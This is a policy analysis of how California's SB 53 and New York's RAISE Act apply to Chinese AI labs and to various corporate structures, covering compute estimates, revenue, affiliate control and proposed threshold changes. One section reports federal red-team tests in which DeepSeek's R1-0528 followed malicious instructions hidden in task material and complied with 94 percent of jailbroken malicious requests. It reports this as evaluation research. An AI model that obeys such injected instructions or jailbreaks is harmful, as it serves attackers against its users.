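The formula leaves out the extra computation that long texts require, and DeepSeek lengthened its training texts in stages from about 4,000 tokens to 1 million. It limited this extra computation with sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only a selection of the earlier ones. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would also add to the total, but they would have to use more than nine times as much compute as pre-training to bring V4-Pro over the threshold. Even if the true total were five times the estimate, it would be less than half of 10^26.

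DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 model that made the company famous, used about a third as much compute as V4-Pro. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It also reported about 2.8 million chip-hours, which allow at most 2 × 10^25 operations at the chips' theoretical top speed for 8-bit numbers (roughly 2 × 10^15 operations per second). Both figures are far below the threshold.

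*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next model, a smaller one from September with at most 16 billion active parameters. The model's base version performs about as well as V4-Pro's in DeepSeek's own tests. A model of that size would need over 1,000 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than thirty times as many as V4-Pro was trained on.

### The other six labs' compute

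Moonshot has probably come closest to the threshold. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's 2025 model, K2, activated 32 billion parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, activates 104.2 billion of its 2.78 trillion parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as V4-Pro, pre-training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. K3's pre-training alone would reach the threshold only with about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2's.

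Reinforcement learning could have added a lot of compute. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which a model can practice tasks, while training and evaluating K3. But with 33 trillion tokens of pre-training, the later stages would need almost four times as much compute as pre-training for K3 to cross the compute threshold.

Zhipu reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens for GLM-5, its main model of early 2026, which works out to about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. MiniMax's M2, from October 2025, activated only 10 billion parameters. Both companies have since released newer models, but their budgets make a training run above 10^26 operations unlikely. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

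Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each afford a large training run. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, has 22 billion active parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^24 operations. Alibaba also has larger models for which it hasn't published both figures, and ByteDance keeps its leading Doubao models closed.

China's chip supply would allow at least one training run above the threshold. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. That would put China's total at the equivalent of around 2 million H100s, not much more than the 1.58 million that Epoch credits to Google DeepMind alone. But at the speed Jack Clark assumed in his 2024 estimate, 50,000 H100s, or 2.5 percent of China's total, could perform 10^26 operations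 in 29 days. A large internet company could free up that many by giving up other work. Operations on chips rented in another country would also count toward the threshold.

So low estimates for these three groups' older models are weak evidence about what the groups have trained since. If one of them has crossed the threshold with a model it hasn't described, outsiders may not know.

### Revenue in the year that counts

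News reports about Chinese AI companies nearly always give annualized revenue. These companies are growing so fast that their annualized revenue can be ten or more times the calendar-year revenue that the state laws use.

Zhipu's annualized revenue was $74 million in January 2026 and $1.6 billion in August, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report on research by Rhodium Group. Those figures appear to cover sales of access to its models. In 2025, Zhipu earned 73.7 percent of its revenue from installing models on customers' machines. If the other 26.3 percent had come in at January's rate all year, its 2025 revenue would have been about $280 million. Zhipu would therefore have had only the basic duties throughout 2026, even if it had trained a frontier model.

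From January 1, 2027, Zhipu's first frontier model would make it a large frontier developer. Even if its revenue only held at August's rate of about $133 million a month, the company would take in $667 million in the last five months of 2026 alone.

MiniMax is a closer case. 虎嗅网's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue was about $100 million in December 2025, between $300 million and $430 million in the spring and over $800 million in August. Interpolating between these figures and holding August's rate through December gives 2026 revenue of a little over $500 million. This estimate is too rough to determine whether the company will exceed the threshold. Neither state's law specifies an exchange rate for converting foreign revenue into dollars, which could matter for a company this close.

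Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's annualized revenue was about $1 billion by September (cited in 张, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*). At that rate, Moonshot would earn $333 million in the last four months of 2026, so it would pass the $500 million threshold if it earned at least $167 million from January to August. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36 percent of Moonshot. If that stake gave Alibaba control, Alibaba's revenue would count too, and Moonshot would easily pass the threshold. But a stake below half does not by itself give control, and Moonshot has since raised money from many other investors.

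Epoch estimates DeepSeek's annualized revenue at about $1 billion, while Rhodium estimates $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). If Rhodium's figure is right, DeepSeek's own sales would not exceed the threshold in 2026 unless they grew quickly in the last months of the year.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each take in more than $90 billion a year, all of which counts toward the revenue threshold. ByteDance and Alibaba would be well above it on AI revenue alone, with annualized totals of about $4 billion and $2.4 billion respectively.

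Publishing a model's weights can keep a developer's revenue down. On August 26, 2026, Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and began selling access to it on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models and hosting companies. Within a day, twelve competitors were selling access to the same model, and by September 15 there were 26. Zhipu's share of the model's OpenRouter traffic fell from 88 percent to 22 percent in twenty days, according to 张. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models.

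The revenue test counts only the developer's share of what customers spend. If customers spent $5 billion a year on a lab's open-weight model and the lab received 8 percent, it would have $400 million in revenue and stay in the lower tier. A closed lab that received the full $5 billion would have ten times the threshold. This difference is fair if the aim is to spare companies that can't afford the duties, since the open lab has less money. But the law may then require less disclosure about a model that more people use.

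### Whether High-Flyer is DeepSeek's affiliate

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund firm. If the two companies are affiliates, High-Flyer's revenue counts toward DeepSeek's total. They are affiliates if Liang controls both, even if High-Flyer owns no shares in DeepSeek.

SB 53 doesn't define control. A court might borrow the general definition in California's Corporations Code, the power to direct a company's management and policies. Press reports in early 2025 put Liang's stake in DeepSeek at about 84 percent and described him as High-Flyer's controlling owner. On those facts, DeepSeek and High-Flyer were clearly affiliates.

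Tencent and the battery maker CATL have since led DeepSeek's second funding round, which had raised 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $16 billion) by November 2026, according to 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. China Money Network gives a valuation of $74 billion. At that valuation, the round's investors would together own about a fifth of the company, too little to take control from a founder who began with 84 percent, unless they also obtained special voting rights. Tencent's revenue therefore probably doesn't count toward DeepSeek's total, while High-Flyer's does.

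Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes DeepSeek as now partly state-owned. A small public stake would not affect the revenue test. But if the Chinese state controlled DeepSeek, a regulator could argue that every other company the state controls is DeepSeek's affiliate. Counting those companies' revenue would put DeepSeek far above the threshold.

High-Flyer's own revenue could be above or below $500 million, because a fund manager's revenue is the fees it charges, not the money it invests for clients. Suppose a firm manages $10 billion, about High-Flyer's size in press reports, and charges 1 percent a year plus a fifth of any gains. In a year without gains, it takes in $100 million. If its funds return 20 percent, it takes in another $400 million, which brings its revenue to the $500 million threshold. DeepSeek's duties in California could therefore depend on how Chinese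 shares performed the year before.

DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai. Its prospectus should show who controls the company and how much it earns, which would make the revenue test much easier to apply. But the test has no legal effect on DeepSeek until it trains a frontier model.

### Users in California and New York

If any of the seven companies' models crossed the compute threshold, it would probably also meet New York's in-state nexus. Moonshot, for example, sells Kimi K3 on its website and through an API, according to Kimi (2026), and a single paying user in New York is enough. Overseas customers provide about 61 percent of MiniMax's revenue, more than half of Moonshot's and about 40 percent of Zhipu's, according to 虎嗅网. Those figures don't list the United States separately, but all three companies probably have American customers.

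American developers use these models heavily. In mid-July 2026, the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, from developers including Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek and MiniMax (Fortune, 2026). Several of Moonshot's best-known users are headquartered in San Francisco. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model partly with Moonshot's Kimi, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for "lower-level work" (Fortune, 2026).

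Use by Californian companies doesn't prove that Moonshot does business with them, since they could run the published weights themselves or pay another host. K3's license makes a business link more likely, because a company that sells access to K3 must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its annualized revenue exceeds $20 million. 张 cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was seeking up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from offering K3 on their cloud services. Contracts like these would weaken any claim that Moonshot had only posted files for download. They would also mean that American companies owed Moonshot money, from which a state might collect a penalty.

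In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement (Brand and Lambert 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*), but the order does not stop private companies or state residents from using them. China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring companies to obtain approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Approval would be automatic for open-source technology, so the proposal would affect closed models more.

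The table gives each company's position. The last column assumes that the company trains its first frontier model in 2027 and has a sufficient link to the state.

| Company | Estimated training compute | 2026 revenue, with affiliates | Likely status in 2026 | Duties in 2027 if a model crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 (V4-Pro) | Near $500 million, more with High-Flyer | No duties | Full or basic, depending on High-Flyer |
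| Moonshot | About 2 × 10^25 (Kimi K3, if trained on 33 trillion tokens) | Near $500 million | Probably no duties | Full or basic |
| Zhipu | 6.8 × 10^24 (GLM-5) | Over $650 million at August's rate | Probably no duties | Full |
| MiniMax | No estimate | Near $500 million | Probably no duties | Full or basic |
| Alibaba | 4.8 × 10^24 (Qwen3); no figure for its largest models | Over $90 billion | Probably no duties; full duties if any model has crossed | Full |
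| ByteDance | No estimate | Over $90 billion | Unclear; full duties if any model has crossed | Full |
| Tencent | No estimate for 2026 models | Over $90 billion | Unclear; full duties if any model has crossed | Full |

### Weak safeguards below the threshold

In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins cited DeepSeek as an example of what the compute test misses. DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, although the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested them and found them far easier to misuse than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

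The center published those tests in September 2025. In one set, the testers hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read for a task. Agents running DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running the American models. In another set, the testers made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

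The first half of Singer and Phillips-Robins's point still holds, since V4-Pro also falls far below the threshold. The second half is about models from 2025, and DeepSeek may have strengthened its safeguards since then. Stronger safeguards would have limited value for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away.

The danger from a model that readily obeys harmful requests depends on its abilities. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. A defender of the thresholds can therefore argue that the laws cover the models that pose new dangers first. But the laws require no safety report when a Chinese lab later releases a model with similar general ability, often as a free download. If a model's abilities justified disclosure when an American company released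 it, the same abilities are still dangerous when another company reaches them.

In their September 2025 analysis of SB 53, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed DeepSeek's R1 among "modern frontier models," alongside OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so R1's training compute includes the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train V3, about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. The staff also wrote that frontier models generally take the most computing power to train, but R1 did not.

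A court would not use this list to apply the law to R1, because the compute threshold in the definition is clear. The list is more useful as evidence for the Department of Technology's yearly review of the definitions. It shows that the definition of a frontier model already excluded R1 when the bill passed, even though the committee counted R1 as one.

### How chip controls keep the count low

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Epoch estimates that since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI investment at 15 to 20 percent of the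 American level.

Chinese labs responded by getting more from each operation. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026. Their main savings directly reduce the number that the state laws count:

- K3 sends each token through only 16 of its 896 experts.
- K3 replaces three-quarters of its attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another, with a cheaper kind whose cost grows in proportion to the length of the text, where the standard kind's cost grows with its square.
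- DeepSeek credits part of V4.1-Flash's improvement to better selection of training text, which raises ability without any extra operations.

Moonshot reports that K3's methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If so, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations to train with K2's methods in mid-2025, enough to reach the threshold, could be matched a year later with about 4 × 10^25 operations using K3's methods.

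American labs make similar gains, but they have usually used them to build stronger models rather than to shrink training runs. With enough chips, Chinese labs might do the same. Federal export controls therefore help keep Chinese labs outside the state disclosure laws, and relaxing the controls could bring some of those labs under the laws.

The export controls do not make a training run above 10^26 operations impossible. Smuggled chips are available, and Chinese chips have improved. The food delivery company Meituan has trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on domestic hardware, which the analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune "would have been inconceivable in October 2022." The chip shortage is more of a constraint when a lab also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions when K3 came out because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

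### Whether a teacher's compute counts

Distillation can lower a model's compute total further, unless the teacher model's compute counts toward it. Whether it does depends on the wording of the definition and on who trained the teacher.

Under the text in AGORA, a model's compute total "shall include" the original training run and later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." A teacher is not a preceding model in this sense, because the student starts from its own parameters and receives only text from the teacher. A regulator could answer that "shall include" sets only a minimum, so other compute can count too, such as the operations that produced the training data. But that reading has no obvious limit, since much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models and no developer could calculate the compute behind all of it.

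The definition of a frontier developer counts only the developer's own compute, so it excludes what another company spent training a teacher model. Of the American model's compute, a Chinese lab that buys its answers has used, at most, the amount that generated them. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so 1 trillion tokens from a teacher with 100 billion active parameters would take 2 × 10^23 operations, or 0.2 percent of the threshold. New York's repealed distillation clause would have counted some models trained this way as frontier models, but nothing in the current laws does.

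The answer is less clear when a lab trains its own teachers. Moonshot trained nine for K3, covering three subject areas at three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled them into a single model. If each teacher took 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and the shared pre-training took 2.1 × 10^25, the total would be 1.11 × 10^26, enough to make K3 a frontier model. K3 would be far below the threshold if only the pre-training and the final distillation counted.

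Moonshot itself would have used all of that compute solely to build K3, so the case for counting it is strong. The argument against counting it is that each teacher is a separate model, and the threshold applies to each model separately. The European Union's AI Act addresses the question more directly than the American definitions do, because one of its recitals includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the American definitions don't mention.

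American companies also distill Chinese models. Thinking Machines, a San Francisco lab, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. The same rule applies, so Kimi's training compute would not count toward Inkling's total.

### When a Chinese lab might cross

The compute behind DeepSeek's largest model roughly tripled between V3 in December 2024 and V4-Pro in April 2026. At that pace, DeepSeek would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in early 2029. Moonshot is moving faster. If K3 used 33 trillion tokens, its pre-training took about seven times as much compute as K2's a year earlier, and another increase of that size would take the next model past the threshold in 2027. Each projection rests on only two models, but Moonshot has also stated its intentions, arguing in K3's technical report that open models have neglected pre-training and that developers must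 scale it up again to keep pace with the best closed models.

The first Chinese lab to cross a threshold would find some of the duties familiar. DeepSeek already publishes a model card for V4 that describes its training data as a mix of public and licensed material. A similar card could serve as the transparency report, so the lower tier's reporting duty would add little work. The full duties would also require a safety framework. In May 2024, Zhipu promised to publish one when it signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

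## Offshore subsidiaries and corporate structure

An AI company usually has more than one legal entity. It may employ researchers through one corporation and sell subscriptions through another, and it can set up a new one in a few days. Moving training, ownership or release to another entity may take the company outside a state's law, depending on which entities that law regulates.

Both laws count affiliates' revenue, but neither has an equivalent rule for compute. In AGORA's text of SB 53, a frontier developer is a "person" who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. New York's definition is the same. An affiliate's compute therefore counts only if the developer itself can be said to have used it.

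SB 53 does not define "person," but the RAISE Act does. Its definition, as published by the New York State Legislature, lists individuals, corporations, joint ventures and other bodies, and ends with any other nongovernmental organization "or group of persons acting in concert." The table applies the two laws' wording to four corporate structures, assuming that the model has a sufficient link to each state.

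| Structure | Frontier developer | Revenue that counts | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| American parent trains through a foreign subsidiary | The subsidiary, and the parent too if it runs the training | The whole group's | "initiated the training of"; "has used" |
| Foreign parent trains abroad; American subsidiary sells access | The parent | The whole group's | "trained" |
| Two affiliates each do part of one training run | California: unclear, perhaps their parent. New York: probably the two together | The whole group's | "the person has used"; "acting in concert" |
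| New company buys finished weights and releases them | The seller | The seller's and its affiliates' | "has trained" |

### An American parent with a foreign subsidiary

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in revenue sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, which trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells nothing. The subsidiary is a frontier developer because it trained the model, and its parent's revenue makes it a large one, so the structure doesn't help the group avoid either the compute or the revenue threshold.

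The parent may also be a frontier developer, because to "initiate" training could mean starting a run or ordering someone else to start it. On either reading, the parent must also have used the compute or intend to use it. The phrase was probably meant to cover unfinished runs. An earlier draft of the RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate printed in June 2025, addressed these by covering anyone who "sets out to train" a sufficiently expensive frontier model.

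The US Supreme Court considered a similar question in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), under a law that makes the operator of a polluting plant pay for the cleanup. The Court held that a parent was not an operator merely because it controlled the subsidiary that ran the plant, but would be one if it managed the plant's pollution itself. By the same reasoning, a parent has used the Singapore subsidiary's compute if its engineers in San Francisco design and launch the run, whichever company rents the chips, but not if it only finances the subsidiary.

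Most large American labs would find it hard to avoid taking part in their offshore subsidiaries' model training, because their leading researchers work in the United States. Moving those researchers abroad would cost far more than publishing a safety framework.

If the subsidiary really does work alone, the parent's release of the model may not trigger a transparency report. The report is due when a frontier developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a "third party," and neither law specifies whether an affiliate is one. If it is, the subsidiary deploys the model when it hands it to the parent. If it isn't, only the parent makes the model available to outsiders, and the parent is not a frontier developer, so the report might never be due. A court could close this gap by treating the parent as the subsidiary's agent. In any case, the subsidiary would need a safety framework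 and have to report incidents.

Moving the developer's ownership offshore does even less to avoid coverage. A company that has trained a frontier model is still the same legal person after a Cayman Islands holding company buys its shares, and the new owner's revenue also counts toward the revenue threshold.

### A foreign parent with an American seller

If a foreign lab trains at home and sells access through an American subsidiary, only the parent is a frontier developer. The subsidiary has used no compute for training, so it doesn't qualify however much it sells, but its sales count toward the parent's total. A parent with $350 million in revenue at home and a subsidiary with $200 million in American sales is over the threshold, provided the $200 million comes from outside customers. Neither law has a rule on whether to count payments between affiliates twice.

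The American subsidiary therefore has no duties, and the parent that does have them may have no American office. If the model runs on the parent's servers, the parent makes it available to American customers even if the subsidiary signs the contracts. If the subsidiary runs its own copy, the parent can argue that it has deployed nothing to a third party. New York's section 1425 applies to the model whichever company runs it.

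An American subsidiary makes enforcement against its parent easier. The subsidiary's activities do not automatically give a court personal jurisdiction over the parent, but a subsidiary that exists only to sell the parent's model may count as the parent's agent. A creditor may also be able to seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary.

### Two affiliates split a training run

Splitting a training run among affiliates is a more promising way to avoid coverage, at least in California. Suppose one affiliate pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model, but neither affiliate has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. On that reading, a lab could divide the nearly 10^27 operations attributed to GPT-6 Astra among ten subsidiaries and have no duties under SB 53.

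A California court would look for a way to avoid that result. The attorney general's best argument would be that a parent that planned the whole run and directed both affiliates "initiated the training" and intended to use all the compute, with the affiliates acting as its agents. The attorney general could also argue that the two affiliates together are the "person," because the singular includes the plural in California's Business and Professions Code and SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally.

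The company would answer that the legislature combined affiliates' revenue and could have done the same for compute. Under FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* (2025), California combines political donations from entities with the same majority owner unless the entities make their decisions independently. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* also included groups "acting in concert" in its definition of a person, but SB 53 does not. This omission is weak evidence because SB 53 dropped the whole definition.

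In New York, two affiliates that carry out a common plan fit the "acting in concert" wording well. Together they are one person that has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The wording could also cover unrelated companies. If two start-ups, each with $300 million in revenue, agree to train half of such a model each, New York could treat them as one large frontier developer with $600 million in revenue. In California, neither would have any duties. A company that downloads a stranger's open weights and trains them further is not acting in concert with the original developer, so the two would not form a group.

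The phrase predates AI regulation. California's Political Reform Act, a 1974 ballot measure, has an almost identical definition (Justia, *CA Govt Code § 82047*, 2025), which a state appeals court described as broad in *Fair Political Practices Com. v. Suitt* (1979). But that act also contains the separate rule for adding up donations, so a developer could argue that the definition lets a state regulate a group without adding its members' amounts together. New York would reply that the RAISE Act counts whatever compute "the person" has used, so if the group is the person, its members' compute is added together. The RAISE Act doesn't specify which member must publish the group's documents or pay its penalties.

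The general doctrines that let courts disregard the separation between companies are of limited help when affiliates split a training run. California courts can apply them if the companies have no real independence and respecting their separation would be unjust. New York courts require that one company completely dominate another and use that domination to commit a wrong. These doctrines mostly make one company answer for another's liability, but neither affiliate in a split run has any liability until a court decides to add up their compute.

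The June 3 draft of the RAISE Act copied SB 1047's clause on affiliates that structure themselves to avoid liability, but the June 9 draft left it out, three days before the legislature passed the bill, according to the dates in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025). Neither New York's nor California's current law includes the clause.

### A new company buys finished weights

Suppose a new company buys the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes them. The company has not trained any model, so it is not a frontier developer in either state, even if it has billions in revenue.

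The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act would have transferred the Act's duties to a company that bought all the rights in a model. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* describes this clause as part of the university exemption, where it would have kept a company from avoiding the duties by buying a university's model. But in the text published by the New York State Senate, the clause applied to any seller. The 2026 amendment removed the clause.

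The seller remains a frontier developer because it "has trained" the model. The sale probably counts as deployment because it lets a third party use and copy the model. If so, the seller must publish a transparency report no later than the sale. Its duties after the sale are less certain. A developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models," and a court might decide that a model it has sold is no longer one of them, in which case nobody would have to report an injury the model later caused.

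A buyer that is already a frontier developer is treated differently, because both laws require a transparency report whenever a frontier developer deploys "a new frontier model." Neither requires the developer to have trained the model itself. If OpenAI bought a rival's unreleased model and deployed it, OpenAI would probably owe a report.

New York requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred," under section 1428, as reproduced by the New York State Senate. If the buyer isn't a large frontier developer, this duty falls on the seller, because the buyer has no statement to renew. The section doesn't require the statement to name the buyer, although the state office can ask for more information. The office may therefore learn that a model has been transferred without gaining any power over its new owner.

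If the seller's owners set up the buyer to escape the law, New York could argue that the two companies are a group acting in concert. Courts in both states can also hold a buyer responsible for the seller's existing liabilities if the buyer is merely the same business under a new name.

A company can acquire a lab's work without buying the lab, as Microsoft did with the start-up Inflection AI in 2024. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and, according to press reports, paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Those models were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. If one had exceeded that threshold, Inflection would have remained its developer, and licensing it would not have made Microsoft a frontier developer.

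Buying the developer itself has a different effect, because the buyer becomes an affiliate. Suppose a frontier developer had $50 million in revenue in 2026, and a company with $40 billion in revenue that year buys it in March 2027. On the most natural reading, the developer becomes a large frontier developer in March rather than the following January, because it and its current affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding year. The same reading would let a parent end a small developer's full duties by selling it mid-year.

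SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 probably made no such difference. Elon Musk controlled both companies beforehand, so they were already affiliates.

### What counts as control

The affiliate rule depends on control, which neither law defines. Federal securities rules and California's Corporations Code describe control in similar terms, as the power to direct a company's management and policies. The federal rules add that this power can come from voting shares, a contract or some other source. A majority of the votes is the usual sign of control, but a minority owner can also have it.

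OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 illustrates the difference between ownership and control. The company announced that Microsoft would hold roughly 27 percent of its new for-profit corporation and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26 percent. The foundation can appoint and remove the corporation's directors, so it has control despite its slightly smaller stake. Microsoft lacks that power, so it is probably not an affiliate. OpenAI exceeds the revenue threshold whether or not Microsoft counts as an affiliate.

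Whether an investor counts as an affiliate could matter for Mistral, whose own revenue was under $500 million in 2025. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which takes in more than €30 billion a year, bought about 11 percent of Mistral in September 2025. If ASML were an affiliate, Mistral would face the full duties instead of the basic ones with its first frontier model. An 11 percent stake does not normally let an investor direct a company, so ASML's revenue probably doesn't count.

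That conclusion is less certain in New York. The state's insurance law presumes that anyone with at least 10 percent of a company's voting shares controls it, unless the facts show otherwise. The RAISE Act contains no such presumption, but the Department of Financial Services administers both laws and can make rules under the act. If the department adopted the same presumption for AI developers, Mistral would have to show that ASML does not control it.

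Several minority investors could together control a developer. California's *Financial Code section 31048*, as reproduced by Public.Law, treats people acting in concert as one person when determining who controls a company. SB 53 has no equivalent, but New York's definition of a person has much the same effect. If three companies that each owned 20 percent of a developer agreed to vote together, New York could count them as one person controlling it and add their revenue to the developer's total. Investors who only bought shares in the same funding round would not be counted as one person.

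### Cloud partners

The customer that decides what to train has "used" the compute, even if a cloud company's chips perform every operation in the training run. Neither current law includes duties like SB 1047's for operators of computing clusters.

A cloud partner is not usually an affiliate either, because being able to threaten to cut off service gives it bargaining power but not the power to run the customer's business. Working closely with a developer also does not make a company an affiliate. The Ohio General Assembly's *S. B. No. 146*, a bill on corporate liability, defines an affiliate to include anyone who "acts in concert with" a company, but the definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not include those words.

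Some cloud partners also invest in the developers they supply. Google supplies chips to Anthropic and owned 14 percent of it in early 2025, with no voting rights or board seats, according to court filings reported in the press. A supply relationship and a stake of this kind do not amount to control. Anthropic's own revenue puts it over the threshold anyway, but a start-up with $100 million in revenue and a similar backer would stay in the lower tier.

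If a deal let a cloud company appoint most of a developer's directors, the cloud company would control the developer, and all of the cloud company's revenue would count. If the cloud company's engineers also helped plan and carry out the training, New York could argue that the two companies acted in concert and were jointly the frontier developer.

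## Proposals to change the triggers

Only the legislature can change the thresholds in SB 53, but California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the compute threshold and replace the revenue test with one based on research spending.

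### The Department of Technology's review

The act sets a goal for each definition. Under section 22757.14, as reproduced by AGORA, "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. The department must take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with any definition in a federal law or regulation as far as the act's purposes allow
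- comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it, ideally before training
- how complicated it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The California Department of Technology collected comments through an online form with a section for each definition and planned to review only those that arrived before June 1, 2026, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department may publish the comments with the commenters' names, but in May the page had no comments or draft recommendations. As of August, the state's list of reports owed to the legislature, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing.

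The first goal gives the department reasons both to lower the compute threshold and to raise it. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations. Some of them advanced the frontier, which suggests that the threshold is too high. But if more than 200 models exceed the threshold by 2030, as analysts expect, many of them will be well behind the leaders, which would be a reason to raise it. No single compute threshold can cover every efficient model at the frontier and exclude every inefficient one behind it.

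The department will also have little evidence from the law itself, although Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first yearly summary of incidents until January 1, 2027, the day the department's recommendations are due. Only frontier developers must report incidents, so even later summaries may reveal little about the companies that the thresholds leave out.

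### The power the attorney general lost

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the law's coverage directly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that month that the attorney general's regulations would define "large developer" from January 1, 2027, and that the 10^26 definition would apply until the first regulation. The attorney general would have had to weigh nearly the same five considerations as the department does now.

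The attorney general could not use that power to add less well-resourced developers, or developers significantly behind the frontier, unless a later law authorized it. The office could have lowered the compute threshold to keep an efficient, wealthy lab covered, but it could only have proposed that the legislature cover a poorly funded lab with a dangerous model.

The September amendments replaced the power to make updates with a yearly report from the department. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the legislature must now adopt any update itself.

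This gives developers more stability, but it is slow. A California bill that passes in September 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after the recommendation behind it. If training compute kept growing at the rate Heim and Koessler described in 2024, the largest training runs would use four times as much compute by then.

### Three developers under each proposal

Three hypothetical developers, all with a sufficient link to the state, show how the main proposals differ:

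- A Chinese lab has released an open-weight model trained with 9.7 × 10^24 operations, the estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It spends $80 million a year on research and has 5 million monthly users on its own website.
- An American start-up has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has $490 million in revenue, spends $600 million on research and has 20 million monthly users.
- A large American lab has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. It has $20 billion in revenue, spends $15 billion on research and has 800 million monthly users.

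| Trigger | Chinese lab | Start-up | Large lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | No duties | Basic duties | Full duties |
| AB 1: 10^25 operations, with full duties above $100 million in research spending | No duties, or basic duties if later training adds about 3 percent | Full duties | Full duties |
| Research spending above $1 billion, with no compute test | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
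| A set score on tests of dangerous abilities | Covered if its model reaches the score | Covered if its model reaches the score | Covered if its model reaches the score |
| 45 million monthly users | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Above 10^25 operations or designated by a regulator, as in the EU | Covered only if designated | Covered unless it rebuts the presumption | Covered unless it rebuts the presumption |

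### Research spending

The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 paper on regulating AI companies as entities would base regulation on the company rather than on any one model. Its example of a trigger was spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's July 2025 transparency proposal mentioned a similar amount as an alternative to its $100 million revenue test.

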